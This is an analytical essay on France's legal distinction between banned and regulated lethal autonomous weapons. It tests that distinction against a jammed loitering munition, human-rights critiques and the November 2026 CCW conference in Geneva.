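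There is less reason to think that his principle changed. The military value of autonomous drones was already obvious when he made his 2023 and 2024 statements, yet in both he endorsed limits that the ministry or its ethics committee had set before the invasion. Neither statement shows how he would apply those limits under the pressure of such a war. The most useful evidence would be his answer on whether a weapon may select a target and fire after it loses contact with its operator. According to the published minutes, no deputy asked him this at the hearings of October 2022, May 2023 and June 2025.

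## Does the French distinction keep a human in control?

The French distinction keeps a human in control of a weapon's mission, but not always of each attack. A commander who has fixed the type of target, the area and the time may let the weapon choose a target and strike it while nobody is watching. The commander's control then depends on how tight those limits are.

### The Red Cross definition and the French ban

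The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting a target includes searching for, identifying and tracking it. Cottier (2023) uses this definition in *Émergence des systèmes d’armes létales autonomes (SALA)*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. He took over the report from Fabien Gouttefarde, one of the two deputies who ran the French inquiry of 2020. Cottier excludes remote-controlled weapons and automatic weapons whose actions are wholly predictable.

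Cottier also calls every weapon that meets the definition a SALA, whereas French officials use the term only for the weapons they renounce. A French minister can therefore promise never to build a SALA while ordering weapons that Cottier would call SALAs.

At the United Nations, France starts from almost the same definition as the Red Cross. France's *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), which sets out the country's views for the Secretary-General, includes an annexed proposal that France wrote with Germany, Italy, Norway and three other European states. The proposal would apply to weapons that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets "without further human intervention", and it divides these weapons into two tiers.

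The proposal would ban the first tier, weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. In the text, this means they can set their own objectives, or change their initial programme or mission framework without any human validation. States would regulate the second tier, which closely matches the ethics committee's description of SALIA.

The French ban covers fewer weapons than the Red Cross definition because it requires that a weapon be able to escape its orders as well as select and attack targets by itself. France and its partners would also ban some other autonomous weapons, such as those that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, but they say humanitarian law already prohibits any weapon that cannot comply with it.

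The Red Cross definition, however, covers the weapons that need rules, not just those that should be banned. Some of them will stay legal under any two-tier scheme, and the disagreement is over which others to ban.

French wording has also shifted between documents. The 2024 proposal is stricter than the 2021 ethics opinion in one way, because it could ban a weapon that rewrote its "initial programme" in flight without human validation, even if the weapon kept to its assigned area and targets. France's *Working Paper* (2024), which the government submitted that November, describes the banned weapons as acting "without any form of human subordination". Read literally, that would exclude almost every weapon from the ban, because somebody has to launch it.

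### A munition that loses its radio link

In the earlier example, an officer sends a munition into a valley for one hour to destroy armoured vehicles. Jamming could cut its radio link before it picks out a vehicle and attacks. None of the texts discusses this case, so the answers here come from applying their wording to it.

Under the Red Cross definition, the munition is an autonomous weapon because it selected and attacked a target without human intervention. It was already one before the jamming cut off the person who might have stepped in, because the definition depends on what a weapon can do.

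The French test depends mainly on whether the munition could change its orders. A lost link or the absence of anyone to approve the strike does little to decide the answer. Chiva's 2024 rule that AI may not define or modify the mission gives much the same result. The table shows how the answers change with the facts.

| What happens after the link fails | Does the Red Cross definition cover the strike? | Does the French ban apply? | Does the munition break Chiva's rule? |
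|---|---|---|---|
| It hits a vehicle that the operator had already marked | No, a person selected the target | No | No |
| It picks an armoured vehicle in the valley within the hour | Yes | No | No |
| It moves to a second valley that the officer approved before launch | Yes | No | No |
| It moves to a second valley on its own calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the area is part of the mission |
| It finds no armour and decides to attack lorries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
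| Jamming also misleads its navigation, and it strikes outside the valley by mistake | Yes | Probably not, since it has not changed its orders | No |

The 2024 proposal concerns systems "capable of" changing their framework, so a munition that stayed in the valley would still be banned if its software allowed it to leave without permission. An investigator would need to examine the software and the mission orders as well as the flight record.

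The last row is the most uncomfortable case for France. A lost munition may do as much harm as one that has rewritten its orders, even though it has followed its orders throughout. French rules would treat the strike as a failure of testing and safeguards. If the forces knew that jamming would probably cause navigation errors, the proposal's separate ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can limit, anticipate and control in the circumstances of their use might apply.

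Even in the second row, where the munition does exactly what the officer ordered, it may not meet France's conditions for use. France's list of what humans must be able to do includes monitoring a weapon's reliability and usability during its deployment. Nobody can monitor a munition that has lost its only link, so on a strict reading the munition is not banned but fails a condition for its use. But France introduces the list with the words "to the extent required by international humanitarian law", and adds that control can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. A French officer could therefore argue that setting the mission was enough control. The armed forces' doctrine would support that argument, since it lets a semi-autonomous weapon finish its mission after losing its link.

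### Is control before launch enough?

Cottier separates three moments at which people can control a weapon. Engineers do so when they design it, a commander does so by deciding to activate it for a particular purpose, and somebody may still be able to intervene while it operates. Jamming prevents that intervention. France relies on control at design and activation, and Cottier says only that control during the operation may be necessary.

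Whether human control is necessary depends on what the law requires of the attacker. Cottier thinks a well-designed machine could follow the rule that attackers distinguish military targets from civilians. He is more doubtful about proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That comparison involves values as well as measurements, so he wants a human to make it. The rule of precaution also requires users to be able to adjust or cancel a weapon's effects if necessary, and he says they can do this only if they can reasonably foresee how the weapon will react.

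An officer can make these judgements in advance for an empty stretch of desert. In a valley with a village, an armoured vehicle may have stopped beside a clinic since the officer last looked, and the munition may identify the vehicle correctly but not the clinic. So the same munition, with the same software and orders, can be under adequate control in one place and not in another. The distinction between SALA and SALIA does not capture this difference, because it sorts weapons by whether they can act outside their orders, so adequate control has to come from the limits on area and time.

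Designers could avoid the problem by making the munition destroy itself when the link fails, an option the ethics committee suggested in 2021. But an enemy could then defeat the munition by switching on a jammer, which onboard autonomy is supposed to prevent. A shorter mission or a smaller area would preserve more of the military benefit, though the munition would miss some targets.

De Rochegonde's Ifri study defends the French approach by arguing that autonomy is a continuum in which people keep a role, rather than an all-or-nothing state. On this view, the munition does not pass from human to machine control when the link fails, because people wrote its software, set its mission and launched it, and they remain responsible for what it does.

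This description is accurate, but it weakens the idea that SALA and SALIA differ in kind. Vie publique's *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), on a government information site, quotes a recent parliamentary report that describes several degrees of autonomy. A system may determine for itself how it acts, or it may go further and assign itself a mission, adapt its objectives or depart from the original intention. The jammed munition has reached the first of these degrees, and the French ban begins near the last. If autonomy comes in degrees, France has to justify its choice of where the ban begins. That people have some role is a weak justification, because people also have a role in laying a landmine.

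### Objections from human rights bodies

Human rights campaigners accept more of the French approach than their slogans suggest. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a September statement to the CCW's expert group, Bonnie Docherty praised a draft text for combining prohibitions with regulations. She also wanted to keep the draft's requirement that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters, which is close to Chiva's rule.

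She objected that the prohibitions should also cover autonomous weapons that target people. She was addressing the CCW draft, but the point applies to the French distinction as well. If the officer in the example had set the munition to hunt soldiers on foot, France would classify it the same way as one that hunts armour. Yet the law protects a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a machine has to detect the surrender or injury from a posture or a gesture.

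France had already answered in general terms in its working paper of November 2024, arguing that the challenges posed by other autonomous weapons "do not call for a ban" and that national measures can ensure that armies use them lawfully. The 2024 proposal would have states control or limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation. A French commander could therefore forbid a munition to attack people, but the proposal does not require this. That is a weak reply, particularly since the ethics committee itself used the example of an armed person with a child's features to show how hard such judgements are, even for soldiers.

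Human Rights Watch also wanted people to remain able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The jammed munition would meet this requirement only if something other than the radio link, such as a timer, could stop it. French policy is looser, as the ethics committee asked for an emergency off switch only "if necessary".

France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH (2026), criticised French diplomacy. In a declaration of 10 November, six days before the CCW's review conference, it called on France to mobilise so that states would negotiate an additional protocol on autonomous weapons, and recommended what the protocol should contain. France had already formally supported "the negotiation and adoption of an Additional Protocol" in its 2024 submission. The commission and the government thus differed less over the form of the rules than over how hard France should push for them.

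### Keeping pace with adversaries

The military argument for autonomy is that an army without it may lose to one that has it. Cottier reports the view that autonomous weapons are the third military revolution, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and that powers that do not invest in them could fall behind. He also warns that such forecasts influence how much governments spend, so they may help produce the arms race they predict.

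The United States uses a version of this argument against a treaty. According to *Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant* (2026), a Developpez.com article, Washington fears that binding rules would leave the field open to adversaries who ignored them. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

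France accepts part of the argument. It says that rules should not "unduly" hamper the development of autonomy, which it expects to make strikes more precise and protect soldiers. The jammed munition is a good example of what an army would lose if a person had to approve every shot. But the argument is no reason to let a munition choose its own mission, and it is a poor reason to let one roam widely, since a munition that hits the wrong vehicle has no military value either. The argument is stronger against the slow conditions, such as testing and legal review, than against the ban.

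### The Geneva conference of November 2026

France wanted the CCW to turn its two tiers into international rules. It partly succeeded on 4 September 2026, when the expert group adopted by consensus a report with elements of a future instrument, "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript (2026). In August, the ICRC had welcomed the draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) as reflecting areas of convergence among states. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the adopted version heavily watered down.

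The 128 member states then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries favour legally binding rules. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, according to Stanciuc, who relies on Politico's reporting. This falls short of the protocol it had supported in 2024. France may have hoped to make the ban on SALA binding and leave the rules for SALIA voluntary, which would fit its preference for national measures, but the reporting leaves out which parts it wanted to be binding.

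The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block any decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and delegates had to continue informally. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the text shrank. Most states had at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, the draft referred to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", close to what France reportedly wanted. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

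The states agreed early on Saturday 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group is to report back in 2028, and the rules may be voluntary. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, told Reuters that the deal showed multilateral diplomacy could still deliver results. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch found the deal "disappointing".

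The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" matters particularly for France because the two terms correspond to its two tiers. States may still include both in the instrument, but they have not committed to doing so. No treaty currently requires any country to distinguish SALA from SALIA or to renounce SALA.

France can reply that existing law already forbids SALA, because no one could be sure that such weapons would keep complying with humanitarian law. In 2022, the Council of Europe committee for which Cottier wrote took a similar view, unanimously, of weapons without meaningful human control. But other states do not have to accept that reading. It also does not fully match the French definition, because a weapon could rewrite its mission and still strike only lawful targets. The French ban goes beyond the law of war by protecting the commander's authority, and that protection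 rests on ministers' promises and an advisory opinion. A later French government could drop it without breaking any treaty on autonomous weapons, although it would still have to respect humanitarian law.

Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, where Russia would have no veto. France has resisted this, arguing in its 2024 working paper that only the CCW can produce measures that the states likely to develop these weapons will accept and apply. If France keeps that view, its distinction cannot become binding international law before 2028, and then only if Russia and the United States consent.
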